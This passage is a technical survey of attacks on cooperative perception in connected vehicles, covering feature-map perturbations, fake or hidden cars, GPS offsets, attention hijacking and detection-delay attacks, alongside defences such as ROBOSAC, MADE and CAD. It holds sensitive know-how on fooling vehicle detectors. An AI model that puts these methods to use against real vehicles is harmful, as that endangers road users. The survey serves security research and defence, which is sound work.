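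A proof that errors stay bounded also does not show that the bound is safe. A guarantee that the gap error eventually stays below a fixed bound is useful only if that bound is smaller than the gap.

The cap on attackers is equally hard to verify. It is most plausible when an attacker has to break into units one at a time. But units from one manufacturer share software, so a single flaw can expose all of them at once and raise the number of compromised units from zero to far above the cap.

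None of the proofs covers learned perception. In all of them, a message is a physical quantity, such as a speed or a voltage, plus an offset. The values in a feature map depend on a trained neural network, and no fixed matrix C relates them to the positions of the cars on the road, so the algebraic test for undetectable attacks does not apply. A false car like the one in the Mcity emulation enters the system before the quantities in these equations are computed, so a controller that is proven stable would still brake for it.

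## Benchmark experiments: attacks on shared perception data

Learned perception has no such proofs, so researchers measure attacks on it by experiment. They take a stored scene that several vehicles scanned at the same time, run the detector on all the vehicles' data, and score its predicted boxes against the true positions of the objects. They then change the data one vehicle sends to simulate a malicious collaborator, run the detector again, and compare the scores.

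Most of these experiments use OPV2V, a dataset from the driving simulator CARLA. According to *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025), it contains 70 scenes in eight simulated towns, 11,464 frames of laser data and 232,913 labelled vehicles. Each scene has two to five connected vehicles. A frame is one sweep of the scanner, usually lasting a tenth of a second. V2XSet is also simulated and adds roadside units, while V2V4Real and V2X-Real contain recordings from real vehicles.

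Because everything else in the stored scene stays the same, any change in the score comes from the attack. But the scene does not change in response to the attack, so the ego vehicle never brakes for a false box. Most scores also treat each frame separately.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Zhang, Jin and colleagues write the ego vehicle's detections in a given frame as

y = g(f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(X_N))

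Here V is the ego vehicle's own sensor data, A the attacker's, and X₁ to X_N the data of the honest collaborators. The function f is whatever processing happens before sending, such as the encoder that produces a feature map, and g covers fusion and detection. The attacker sends f(A) + δ instead of f(A), which changes the detections to y′, and looks for the δ that solves

maximise I(y′) subject to C(δ)

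The function I measures how well the new detections serve the attacker. If the attacker wants to hide a car, for example, it could reward low confidence in every box at that car's position. The constraint C keeps the change inconspicuous, for example by letting each number in the feature map change by at most ε.

An attacker with the model's weights can calculate how a slight change in each number of the perturbation δ would affect the model's output. The attacker moves every number a small step in the direction that helps the attack, cuts back any that exceed the limit ε, and repeats. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). With ε = 0.1, a feature value of 0.80 can end up between 0.70 and 0.90.

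### Early work: errors anywhere in the scene

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment that later attacks build on in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*. They used lidar recordings from real self-driving cars, which a simulator had re-rendered from the viewpoints of other vehicles in the scene. The attacker could change each feature value by at most 0.1 and tried to cause as many errors as possible anywhere in the scene. Random noise of the same size did not affect detection.

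The attack did much less damage when more honest vehicles took part. With only the ego vehicle and the attacker, average precision (AP) at an overlap of 0.7 fell from 82% to 8%. With four vehicles in total it fell from 90% to 52%, and with six from 93% to 76%. Averaging explains much of this difference. If the fusion step takes the mean of all feature maps, a change of 0.1 in one of them moves the mean by 0.05 with two vehicles but by less than 0.02 with six. Replacing the mean inside the fusion network with a median, which extreme values affect less, raised AP under attack with six vehicles to 86%, but lowered it by about two points when nobody attacked.

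Adding attackers reversed the benefit of having more vehicles. Among six vehicles, two attackers who coordinated their changes lowered AP to 55%, and three lowered it to 35%. Three who worked separately lowered it only to 52%. Honest vehicles also give the least protection where few connected cars are nearby, which is likely to be common while the technology spreads.

Tu and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not have the victim's weights. The attacker trained a substitute network with the same architecture on the same dataset, used it to compute the changes, and sent them to the victim. With two vehicles, AP fell only from 82.2% to 81.3%. Two networks trained separately can detect cars equally well while storing the information in different places, so a change that hides a car in one is close to noise in the other. When the attacker intercepted the victim's feature maps and trained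 the substitute to produce maps that a second network could not distinguish from the victim's, AP fell to 72.5%, still far above the 8% under the white-box attack.

Retraining the detector on attacked examples removed almost all of the attack's effect, leaving average precision (AP) at 83%. This defense worked best when the attacks used in training matched those the detector later faced. With four vehicles, a model trained against one attacker kept an AP of 90% against one attacker but 75% against three.

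This attack is unrealistic and conspicuous by current standards. The attacker needed every vehicle's data for the current frame before sending its own. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues reproduced the attack on OPV2V scenes, it added an average of 56 false boxes per frame, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way. When the attacker chose a location in advance, the attack inserted a car there in only 21.7% of attempts and removed one in 14.0%.

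### Inserting or removing a chosen car

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (USENIX Security 2024) designed attacks that each target a single object. They report 211 traffic scenarios and, for the simulated data, evaluated 300 insertion cases and 300 removal cases. Each case lasted ten frames and included three to five connected vehicles, with the target within 30 metres of the victim.

To insert a car under early fusion, the attacker places a 3D car model at the chosen spot and moves the points of every laser beam that would hit it onto the model's surface. Each beam still returns one point, and the attacker favours points on the sides that honest vehicles can see. The attack succeeded in 86.0% of cases.

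Removing a car is harder, because the honest vehicles' points on it stay in the combined cloud. Replacing the attacker's own points with bare road worked in only 5% of cases. The researchers therefore searched offline for a distorted shape whose points make the whole cluster look unlike a car, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate shapes and keeps the best. The shape alone raised success to 17%, and spreading the points more densely over its surface raised it to 87.3%. The attacker needs to query the detection model but does not need its weights.

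Under intermediate fusion, the attack uses the model's weights and has to finish within one 100-millisecond sensor cycle, which leaves time for one optimisation step. With a single step alone, the success rate was 63 percentage points lower for insertion and 48 lower for removal than with an unlimited search. Zhang, Jin and colleagues recovered most of this loss by starting the search from the feature map of a doctored point cloud, which was already close to the desired result, and by carrying the changes over from one frame to the next, so that each step improved on the last. The changes were limited only to a 5-by-5-metre square around the target and to the normal range of feature values.

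The attacker prepares each change one frame ahead. During frame 1, it computes a change from the data that all participants have already sent and shifts it to where the target will be in frame 2. It adds the change to its own message as soon as frame 2 arrives. The computation took 89 milliseconds on average on an in-vehicle computer. The attack inserted fake cars in 90.0% of cases and removed real ones in 99.3%.

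Any overlap again counts as a success in the insertion figures. The average overlap score was 0.55 under early fusion and 0.46 under intermediate fusion, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject many of these boxes. Those boxes could still make a car brake, since a false car half a length from its intended place also blocks the road.

When the researchers randomly dropped 10% of all messages, the attacks' success rate fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, partly because some of the attacker's messages were lost. Removing objects was hard against FPV-RCNN, which fuses proposed boxes in a second stage, much as late fusion does. The researchers' defence compares the vehicles' maps of free and occupied road.

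### Falsified positions

An attacker can falsify only the position sent with the sensor data. Because the ego vehicle uses that position to align the data it receives, a one-metre error moves everything the sender detected by one metre. In *AdvGPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) searched for the most harmful errors within the normal error range of satellite positioning. They allowed errors of up to 1.118 metres horizontally, 1.395 metres in height and 0.141 degrees in heading, which are average errors from an earlier measurement study.

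The experiment used 594 OPV2V frames from a digital copy of Culver City in Los Angeles. The attacker optimised the false position offsets on a simple model of its own, without using the victims' weights. Without an attack, five fusion models scored between 0.90 and 0.93 average precision (AP) at an overlap threshold of 0.5, while a car that used only its own sensors scored 0.56. Under attack, the five models fell to between 0.30 and 0.50, below the score of the car using only its own sensors.

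Random offsets within the same limits caused much of this loss, lowering the models' accuracy by 26 to 37 percentage points. Optimising the offsets lowered it by another 15 to 23. Wang, Muller and colleagues criticise the study because the tested models assume nearly exact positions, and they say the attack does only marginally more damage than random noise. The first criticism is fair, since a system that loses a third of its accuracy to normal positioning errors is not ready for the road, but the second understates the additional loss from optimisation.

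Unlike an insider attack, *AdvGPS* appears to shift the reported positions of all the ego vehicle's neighbours at once, which would require either several compromised cars or a radio transmitter that misleads the satellite receivers of every car nearby. Its transfer results also differ sharply from those for feature maps. A position error has the same meaning in every model, so an attacker does not need to know how the victim's network stores its information.

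### Taking over the attention weights

Tu and colleagues found that honest vehicles dilute an attack. SOMBRA, the attack in *From Threat to Trust*, gets around this by exploiting attention, which many newer models use to combine feature maps. Attention gives more weight to the vehicles whose data seem most relevant. At each location, the network multiplies the ego vehicle's features by each sender's to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.

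Suppose N vehicles start with equal scores and the attacker raises its own by Δ. Its weight becomes

α = e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1)

Among five vehicles, each normally has a weight of 20%. Raising the attacker's score by 1.6 increases its weight to 55%, and raising it by 3 increases its weight to 83%. Small feature changes are enough to do this because the score sums over all the channels of the feature map, typically hundreds of numbers per location. If there are 256 channels and the ego vehicle's values average 1 in size, a change of only 0.1 per channel can raise the score by up to 1.6. SOMBRA jointly optimises for this weight and the removal of objects.

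The attack also needs less information than earlier ones. The attacker uses the victim's feature map from the previous frame and receives nothing from the honest collaborators, which may be out of the attacker's radio range. Computing the changes took 51 milliseconds per frame on a test car's computer.

Wang, Muller and colleagues report that SOMBRA succeeds in 99% of attempts, but this holds for only two of the four models they tested. When the victim could see the target car with its own scanner, SOMBRA removed the car in 99.6% of frames on AttFusion, 99.1% on CoAlign, 97.4% on V2VAM and 78.2% on Where2comm. The attack was also conspicuous on Where2comm, where overall average precision fell from 0.91 to 0.20. Average precision stayed above 0.8 on the other three models.

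The paper's comparison with older methods also needs care because the experiments had different rules. The earlier type of attack removed the target from AttFusion's detections in only 15.3% of frames, although Zhang, Jin and colleagues had reported 99.3% for their own removal attack. In the newer experiment, the attacker had no data from the honest vehicles, and a removal counted only if the frame contained at most two false boxes. The older method often exceeded that limit because it scattered false boxes around the scene. The older method performed slightly better than SOMBRA on V2VAM.

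SOMBRA could also try to hide every object at once. In ordinary OPV2V scenes, it left the victim with no detections in more than 99.7% of frames on three of the models and in 55% of frames on Where2comm. The researchers then simulated a traffic jam with 50 connected cars, where each vehicle would receive an average of 2% of the victim's attention. The attacker still held more than 90% of that attention at a moderate perturbation strength. More than 99% of the objects disappeared on three models, and 71% disappeared on Where2comm.

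A later test supports the claim that SOMBRA reliably changes the attacker's message. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) decoded that message without the other vehicles' data and found that SOMBRA had erased the chosen object in every eligible case, compared with 63.5% for a standard PGD attack. This doesn't show how often the fused result would miss the object. The study also found that SOMBRA's changes cover the whole map, which makes them easier to detect with LUCIA, a defence that Wang, Muller and colleagues published alongside the attack.

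### Delaying the result

The attacks described above produce wrong detections. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead makes correct detections arrive too late. The attack targets non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes, so ten times as many boxes can require a hundred times as many comparisons.

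The attacker changes its feature map so that the victim's detector proposes as many confident boxes as possible. The boxes must be small, spread out and at a plausible height, because overlapping or implausible ones would quickly be discarded. The attacker works from the victim's previous feature map and adjusts it for the cars' movement since then. On AttFusion, the average number of proposals rose from 44 to 1,236 per frame.

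The delay depended on the model and the graphics card. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if processing one frame took more than 1.5 seconds, a threshold they took from research on collision warnings.

| Fusion model | Normal time, RTX 2080 Super | Under attack, RTX 2080 Super | Frames over 1.5 s | Under attack, RTX 4090 | Frames over 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.04 s | 2.98 s | 99.6% | 1.29 s | 1.1% |
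| CoAlign | 0.05 s | 4.08 s | 100% | 1.73 s | 99.8% |
| V2VAM | 0.04 s | 1.01 s | 15.3% | 0.48 s | 0% |
| Where2comm | 0.05 s | 2.25 s | 96.9% | 1.04 s | 0.6% |

The paper's headline result, more than 3 seconds with a 100% success rate, therefore comes from CoAlign on the older card. The researchers' test vehicle has an RTX 2080 Super, but the vehicle did not drive. Its computer processed OPV2V frames instead of live sensor data.

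Most frames take less than 1.5 seconds on the faster card. However, a perception system that receives new data every 100 milliseconds falls behind if a frame takes longer than that to process, and even the smallest delay in the table is almost five times as long. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 41 metres in the 2.98 seconds that AttFusion needed on the older card.

Limiting the number of boxes that enter the clean-up step helped only partly and risks discarding real cars in busy traffic. The ROBOSAC defence, which looks for dishonest collaborators by running the detector repeatedly on different groups of vehicles, restored much of the accuracy but raised the slowdown on AttFusion from 81 times to 778 times. A car could also set a deadline and fall back on its own sensors when the shared result is late. This would limit the delay, but the attacker would still end the cooperation.

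### Vehicles that run different models

In all the feature attacks above, the vehicles run the same network. Cars from different manufacturers probably won't, and a car with a laser scanner may have to cooperate with one that has only cameras. Newer designs therefore add a translation step that converts incoming features into a form the ego vehicle's network can use. Tu and colleagues' failed transfer suggests that these differences between vehicles might protect against attack.

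In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues tested five shared-perception designs in September 2026 and found that the usual step-by-step search for attacks makes some designs look safer than they are. In three of the five, the search receives a useful signal for fewer than 1% of the numbers in the attacker's message, those at the exact position of the target. The search changes only these numbers, so the neighbouring cells still produce a box around the car.

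The HetPoison attack uses a neural network trained in advance to produce the changes. Training takes 6 to 16 minutes on the attacker's own copy of a cooperative system, and the network also learns to alter each object's surroundings. The attack then takes about 2 milliseconds per frame on an embedded computer, while the strongest step-by-step search took between 2.3 and 28.6 seconds.

The researchers used OPV2V-H, a version of OPV2V with mixed sensors, and V2X-Real, which contains recordings from two connected cars and two roadside units. The table gives AP at an overlap of 0.5 when the attacker had trained on the same design as the victim's. The V2X-Real results in the table pair a car's laser scanner with a roadside one.

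| Design | How it translates features | Simulated: before | Simulated: after | Real: before | Real: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | Each sender's encoder learns a shared format | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| STAMP | Small adapter networks convert to and from a shared format | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| CodeFilling | Senders transmit entries from a fixed codebook | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
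| GenComm | The receiver regenerates features from a compact sketch | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| UniTrans | One network translates between all formats | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

CodeFilling held up best, probably because a sender can choose only among existing codebook entries, so many small changes disappear when the system rounds to the nearest one. GenComm looked fairly safe in simulation but lost most of its accuracy on the real recordings, so results on one dataset are not enough to judge a design.

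Attacks trained on either HEAL or STAMP transferred to the other with almost no loss of effectiveness. Attacks trained on other designs failed against CodeFilling, where AP stayed at about 0.85, and were much weaker against UniTrans. So a mixture of models protects cars only if their translation steps differ enough, and a common standard for exchanging features could remove that protection.

Wang and colleagues let the attacker make large changes to the shared data. Each number could change by as much as the ego vehicle's own value at that position, or by the average value where its own was close to zero. Random noise of that size reduced HEAL's score from 0.87 to 0.74, and the optimised changes did much more damage. On HEAL and STAMP, they hid 39% and 51% of the objects that only the ego vehicle's own scanner had picked up, so the ego vehicle would have been safer without the shared data.

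### From single frames to a moving car

To be dangerous, an attack has to hide a car over many consecutive frames, because driving software tracks objects over time and can keep a car in memory when the detector misses it briefly. A high success rate per frame does not show that an attack can do this. If frames were independent, an attacker with a 99% success rate per frame would hide a car for ten frames in a row, or one second, about 90% of the time. At the 78% that SOMBRA achieved on Where2comm, the attacker would do so only 8% of the time. Real frames are not independent, because a car that is hard to hide in one frame is usually hard to hide in the next, so neither figure predicts how often an attack would succeed in practice.

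Wang, Muller and colleagues picked a random object in each frame, so their 99% doesn't mean that the same car vanished for any length of time or that it was in the victim's way. The fixed targets of Zhang, Jin and colleagues are closer to a real threat because each one follows a set path near the victim for a full second.

*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) presents an attack planned over several frames. The attacker stores earlier feature maps from all the vehicles and uses them to estimate where a false object would be most believable. It then searches for the best place and moment to insert one that persists across frames. Even a persistent false car may not affect driving if it appears in a lane the victim does not intend to use.

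## Benchmark experiments: checking collaborators against each other

Two honest vehicles that scan the same patch of road at the same moment should detect the same objects. Defences against insiders therefore have the ego vehicle look for messages that contradict its own data, other vehicles' data or its results from a moment earlier, and exclude their senders from the fusion.

Checking collaborators against each other is difficult because honest ones also disagree. They have small position and timing errors, and each detects objects that the others cannot. If a roadside unit reports a cyclist hidden behind a lorry, its report conflicts with the ego vehicle's own detections, just as an attacker's report of a nonexistent cyclist would. A defence that removes every collaborator that reports something new also removes the benefit of cooperating.

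Most of the tests use V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset in which several vehicles scan the same junction five times a second. Researchers attack the stored frames as in the experiments above and compare average precision (AP) with and without the defence. To be useful, a defence must achieve a higher AP than the ego vehicle does on its own, because a car can always get that score by ignoring its collaborators.

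### Sampling collaborators until the results agree

In *Among Us*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) adapted random sample consensus, an established method for fitting a model to data that contain outliers. In their version, ROBOSAC, the ego vehicle runs the detector on its own data. It then picks a random subset of collaborators, fuses their feature maps with its own, runs the detector again and compares the two sets of boxes. If the difference is below a threshold, it accepts the fused result. Otherwise it draws another subset. If it reaches its limit of draws, it uses its own detections.

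The limit follows from probability. If a share e of the collaborators is dishonest, a subset of s collaborators is free of attackers with probability (1 − e)^s. The chance that N draws in a row all include an attacker is then [1 − (1 − e)^s]^N. Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the desired assurance, and solving for N gives

N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − e)^s), rounded up.

If one in five collaborators is dishonest, 64% of randomly drawn pairs contain only honest collaborators. The other 36% fail, so five draws all fail 0.6% of the time, and the chance of drawing at least one honest pair is more than 99%. With four draws it is 98.3%.

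The formula treats each pick as independent, which is accurate for a large group but not for the five collaborators the ego vehicle had in the test. With one attacker among them and subsets of four, the formula gives a 41% chance of drawing a clean subset and a limit of nine draws. But only one of the five possible subsets is clean, so the true chance is 20%, and nine draws succeed only 87% of the time. This is close to the 89% that Li and colleagues measured. Reaching 99% would take 21 draws.

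The next results come from a single 100-frame V2X-Sim scene in which one of the five collaborators was an attacker. ROBOSAC searched for three honest collaborators.

| Detector input | AP at an overlap of 0.5 | Frames with three honest collaborators found |
|---|---|---|
| All collaborators, no defence | 0.40 | – |
| Ego vehicle alone | 0.64 | – |
| ROBOSAC, 1 draw | 0.70 | 45% |
| ROBOSAC, 3 draws | 0.75 | 77% |
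| ROBOSAC, 5 draws | 0.77 | 96% |
| ROBOSAC, 7 draws | 0.77 | 100% |
| Three honest collaborators, known in advance | 0.78 | – |

Even one draw outperformed the ego vehicle alone, but each draw requires another run of the detector. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, detection took 17 milliseconds for the ego vehicle's own data and 27 for each fused subset. At five frames a second, the system has time for about seven draws per frame, but at ten it has time for only three. A stable group of collaborators requires less computation, because the ego vehicle can keep ignoring an attacker once it has found one. The system then processed 37 frames a second instead of 14.

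### Splitting the group in half

*CP-Guard* (2024) and *CP-uniGuard* (2025) criticise ROBOSAC for needing the share of attackers in advance, which a car on the road does not know. Li and colleagues had partly addressed this by having the ego vehicle trust all collaborators at first, then try smaller subsets until one agrees with its own detections. This method estimated the share of attackers to within 0.02 on average, but took about 8 draws when one of five collaborators was an attacker and 59 when four were.

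CP-Guard avoids the estimate by randomly splitting the collaborators into two halves. The ego vehicle fuses each half's data with its own and compares the result with its own view. It accepts a half that agrees and splits one that does not, until it has isolated every attacker or found enough honest collaborators. With five collaborators, this never takes more than eight checks, whereas ROBOSAC needed up to 46 to find all the honest ones. The averages were similar, at 6.7 checks for CP-Guard and 7.1 for ROBOSAC, and ROBOSAC needed fewer when four of the five collaborators were attackers. CP-Guard's main advantage is its predictable worst case, which matters for a system that has to finish before the next frame arrives.

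The researchers also tested CP-Guard on a different task, in which the network labels each cell of a top-down map as road, pavement, vehicle and so on. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true areas. Without an attack, cooperation scored 40.5% and the ego vehicle alone scored 37.1%. A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack lowered the cooperative score to 14.3%, and CP-Guard raised it to 39.3%. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, cooperation with CP-Guard scored 38.0%, less than one point above the ego vehicle alone.

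The defence worked best at a similarity threshold of 0.08. At 0.02 it missed the attacker and the score fell to 26.0%, while at 0.15 the ego vehicle rejected so many honest collaborators that it scored 37.5%, almost the same as without collaboration. The paper's pseudocode handles the halves correctly but reverses the comparison when only one collaborator is left to check, so it accepts that collaborator if the similarity is too low.

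### Testing each collaborator separately

*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) checks collaborators one at a time with two tests. One test compares the ego vehicle's own boxes with those it gets after fusing a single collaborator's data. Its score, the match loss, rises when an object's confidence drops or its box moves, but not when confidence increases, so an honest collaborator that makes a faint object clearer passes. For the same reason, an inserted car that leaves the ego vehicle's own boxes intact should add little to the score.

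The other test examines the features with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The researchers trained it on the changes that honest collaborators cause in the fused feature map, so it reconstructs such changes well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests an attack.

To decide whether a score is too high, MADE compares it with stored scores from honest pairs of vehicles. Suppose 40 of 2,800 honest pairs scored at least as high as the collaborator under test. Its p-value, the estimated chance that an honest collaborator would score at least this high, is then 41/2,801, or 1.5%. MADE runs two tests on each collaborator and removes it if either p-value is at most 2.5% or both are at most 5%. This rule, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, is meant to keep false alarms near 5% across the two tests.

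On V2X-Sim, with one attacker among three collaborators, MADE caught 96% of attackers who could change each feature value by up to 0.1. It raised AP from 0.36 to 0.58, compared with 0.60 for a perfect defence. With the limit halved to 0.05, it caught only 59%, but the weaker attack lowered AP only to 0.53 even without a defence.

The false positive rate at the 0.1 limit was 6.9%. With three honest collaborators and ten frames a second, that means about two wrong removals every second. A test on DAIR-V2X, which holds recordings from real roads, indicates roughly how much such removals reduce accuracy. Each scene pairs one car with one roadside unit, so a perfect defence against a dishonest unit leaves the car with only its own data, at an AP of 0.59. Under attack, MADE came within 0.3 percentage points of that. When nobody attacked, it lowered AP from 0.65 to 0.61, losing most of what the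 roadside unit contributed. Using the match loss alone kept AP at 0.65, so the feature test caused the drop.

Attackers who coordinate can divide the damage so that each one looks harmless when tested alone. With all three collaborators dishonest, MADE's AP was 5.6 percentage points below that of a perfect defence when they computed their changes jointly, and 1.1 points below when they worked independently.

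### Learning what an attack looks like

*CP-Guard+* replaces these statistical tests with a trained classifier. It subtracts the collaborator's feature map from the ego vehicle's, and the classifier uses the difference to label the collaborator honest or malicious. This takes less computing than repeated fusion because the ego vehicle doesn't have to run the detector for each suspect. To train the classifier, the researchers built a dataset of 42,200 labelled examples from V2X-Sim with five kinds of attack. Their training objective pulls honest examples together and pushes malicious ones away, so that unfamiliar attacks are more likely to stand out.

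When each feature value could change by up to 0.1, the classifier caught at least 98.9% of attacks computed in many small steps, such as PGD, but only 57% of those computed in a single step and 56% of random noise. With changes of up to 0.25, it caught more than 92% of every kind. The false positive rate was below 0.2% in both cases. Against one attacker with the 0.25 limit, average AP over three kinds of attack was 0.72 for CP-Guard+, 0.65 for MADE, 0.62 for ROBOSAC and 0.25 without a defence. Against a stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, MADE scored 0.65 and CP-Guard+ scored 0.61.

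These detection rates are for the kinds of attack that the classifier was trained on. Li and colleagues show how much this can matter for adversarial training, which teaches the detector itself to withstand attacks. A detector trained on PGD attacks reached an AP of 0.76 against PGD but only 0.43 against Carlini-Wagner, far below the 0.64 that the ego vehicle reached alone. ROBOSAC, which involves no training on attacks, reached 0.78 against PGD and 0.75 against Carlini-Wagner. One advantage of adversarial training over the other defences is that it adds no checks while the car is driving.

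### Maps of free and occupied road

The attacks in all these tests scatter errors over the whole scene. Zhang, Jin and colleagues designed their defence, CAD (Collaborative Anomaly Detection), for an attacker who inserts or removes a single car. A car covers about 10 square metres in a scene of more than 4,000 square metres, so comparing whole scenes can easily miss it.

Under CAD, every vehicle broadcasts an occupancy map along with its perception data. To make the map, a vehicle removes the laser points that hit the ground or lie off the road, groups the rest into objects and marks their outlines as occupied. It marks the road between its scanner and the nearest object in each direction as free. Everything behind an object, or more than 50 metres away, is marked as unknown. The map is a set of polygons of about 10 kilobytes, and it includes each object's motion so that receivers can align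 maps made at slightly different times.

The ego vehicle then compares the maps with each other and drops any region that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied, but always keeps its own map. Next, it compares the merged map with the detector's output. A box on free road suggests an inserted object, and an occupied patch without a box suggests a removed one. The attacker can send a false map that matches its false data, but it cannot change the honest vehicles' maps.

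Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks at a false positive rate below 3%. It caught between 81% and 84% of the group's targeted attacks on early and intermediate fusion, and every instance of the older, scene-wide attack by Tu and colleagues. Its false positive rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for cars, because a small position error can look like a contradiction when the object is small.

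The researchers also tested attackers who adapt to the defence. An attacker can send a map full of contradictions so that the ego vehicle discards large parts of the merged map. In the worst case, the ego vehicle has only its own map left. CAD then flags about 70% of inserted objects in the whole scene, down from about 80%, and between 24% and 29% of removed objects, down from around 40%.

Timing matters more. When the researchers delayed half of all frames by 100 milliseconds and switched off the motion correction, CAD flagged only 35% of insertions and 15% of removals at a false positive rate below 5%. With the correction, it flagged 60% of insertions and 40% of removals. The check took 92 milliseconds on a car's computer, just within one sensor cycle.

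Other vehicles' maps clearly help, since a comparable check that used only the ego vehicle's own map flagged 9 to 15 percentage points fewer false detections. CARLO, an earlier defence against laser spoofing, checks each point cloud separately for objects that too many beams pass through. When the attacker let fewer beams through, the share of insertions CARLO flagged fell from 78% to 64%, and its false positive rate rose from 4% to 15%. This change lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6 percentage points. It is easier for an attacker to make its own data look physically plausible than to make them match what an honest vehicle recorded.

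Zhao and colleagues left CAD out of their comparison because it requires vehicles to exchange an extra kind of message, while MADE uses only the feature maps that vehicles already share.

### Giving each collaborator a trust score

Removing a collaborator over one suspicious frame is drastic. LUCIA, the defence that accompanied SOMBRA, instead builds trust into the attention weights that the attack exploits. In the earlier example, an attacker among five vehicles raised its attention score by 3 and received 83% of the ego vehicle's attention. If the network multiplied the attacker's share by a trust factor and then rescaled all shares to add up to 1, the attacker would receive 33% with a factor of 0.1 and 5% with a factor of 0.01. Such a scheme lets an honest vehicle that scores badly in one frame keep contributing, but it does the same for an attacker whose trust is only somewhat reduced.

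Trust can also accumulate over time. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MATE, a method by Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) that updates each vehicle's score according to how well its observations fit those of the others. The system must track objects from frame to frame and work out which vehicles should be able to detect each one, because a vehicle should not be penalised for missing a car hidden behind a lorry.

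A simple Bayesian score shows how such an update works. Each vehicle starts with one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement, so its trust is 1/2. After 18 observations that agree with those of other vehicles, its trust is 19/20, or 95%. If its next ten observations contradict the other vehicles, its trust falls to 19/30, or 63%. An occasional honest error lowers the score only slightly, but the score also falls slowly when a vehicle behaves well for a while and then attacks. Giving recent observations more weight makes the score respond faster, but honest errors then lower it more.

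### When the ego vehicle's own data may be false

ROBOSAC, MADE and the CP-Guard methods compare collaborators with the ego vehicle's view, and CAD keeps the ego vehicle's map whenever it conflicts with a collaborator's. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt this reference, for example by spoofing the ego vehicle's scanner. Their defence, PRBI (pseudo-random Bayesian inference), uses the last accepted frame as the reference instead.

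Traffic changes little between frames, so honest results should also change little. Yu and colleagues compare frames using the Jaccard similarity, the number of matching boxes divided by the number of distinct boxes across both frames. If two frames have ten boxes each and nine match, the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. If only four match, it is 4/16, or 0.25. In the tests, honest frames averaged about 0.8 and attacked frames rarely exceeded 0.3, so the researchers set the alarm threshold at 0.35.

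After an alarm, PRBI divides all vehicles, including the ego vehicle, into two groups. It fuses each group's data separately and compares both results with the reference. If the division is random, each attacker is equally likely to land in either group, so a group contains none of the k attackers with a probability of about 1/2^k. The share of groups that pass the comparison therefore gives an estimate of k. If a quarter pass, there are probably two attackers.

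PRBI also records how often each vehicle belonged to a group that passed, and uses Bayes' theorem to estimate from this record the probability that the vehicle is honest. In later frames it puts the most suspicious vehicles in one group and the rest in the other. Once the estimated number of attackers stops changing, it excludes the suspected attackers and ends the checks. Yu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true number, but the proof assumes that every group containing an attacker fails the comparison.

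With five vehicles, PRBI needed 2.5 extra checks per frame on average, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC and 6.7 for CP-Guard's halving method. Yu and colleagues don't report the time in milliseconds. If each check took the 27 milliseconds that Li and colleagues measured for a fused detection, PRBI would add about 68 milliseconds per frame and ROBOSAC about 190. Group size hardly affects the number of checks per frame, but larger groups need more frames. Five vehicles took about four frames, 15 took about 100 and 20 took up to 500, which is 50 seconds at ten frames a second.

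PRBI identified every attacker in these tests. When two of the five vehicles were dishonest, it also excluded honest vehicles in 6% of cases. In that setting, a PGD attack lowered AP from 0.81 to 0.17, and PRBI raised it to 0.69. One vehicle alone scored 0.56. PRBI regained between 79.4% and 86.9% of the precision lost to the attack, although the paper's abstract gives these figures as percentages of the precision before the attack.

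The method still assumes that the first frame is correct. If an attack is already under way when the ego vehicle starts to cooperate, the false result becomes the reference, and genuine data then appears anomalous.

### What agreement requires

| Defence | What it compares | What it has to trust | Attacks in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC, CP-Guard | Ego vehicle's results with and without a group of collaborators | Ego vehicle's own data | Errors across the scene |
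| MADE | Ego vehicle's boxes and features with and without one collaborator | Ego vehicle's own data and stored honest examples | Errors across the scene |
| CP-Guard+ | Ego vehicle's features with one collaborator's | Ego vehicle's own data and labelled attacks | Errors across the scene |
| CAD | Detected boxes with shared occupancy maps | Ego vehicle's own map and one honest view of the target | One chosen object |
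| PRBI | Results from successive frames | The first frame | Errors across the scene |

Comparisons between vehicles work only where their views overlap, and the test scenes have a lot of overlap. The vehicles in V2X-Sim gather around one junction. In CAD's tests, with three to five connected cars per scene, the maps from honest vehicles covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. On a road with only one attacker and one victim, there is no third vehicle to show that a car reported in the victim's blind spot is false.

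A defence can work without an honest majority if it has a trusted reference. MADE held up fairly well even when all three collaborators were attackers, because the ego vehicle's own data were true. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version that has no stored honest examples and instead looks for outliers among all the vehicles' results. Its AP was 0.46 with one attacker among four vehicles, compared with 0.58 for the standard version, and fell to 0.35 with two attackers and 0.24 with three. CAD also needs a majority of honest vehicles to identify the sender of false data by vote, although one honest witness is enough to raise the alarm.

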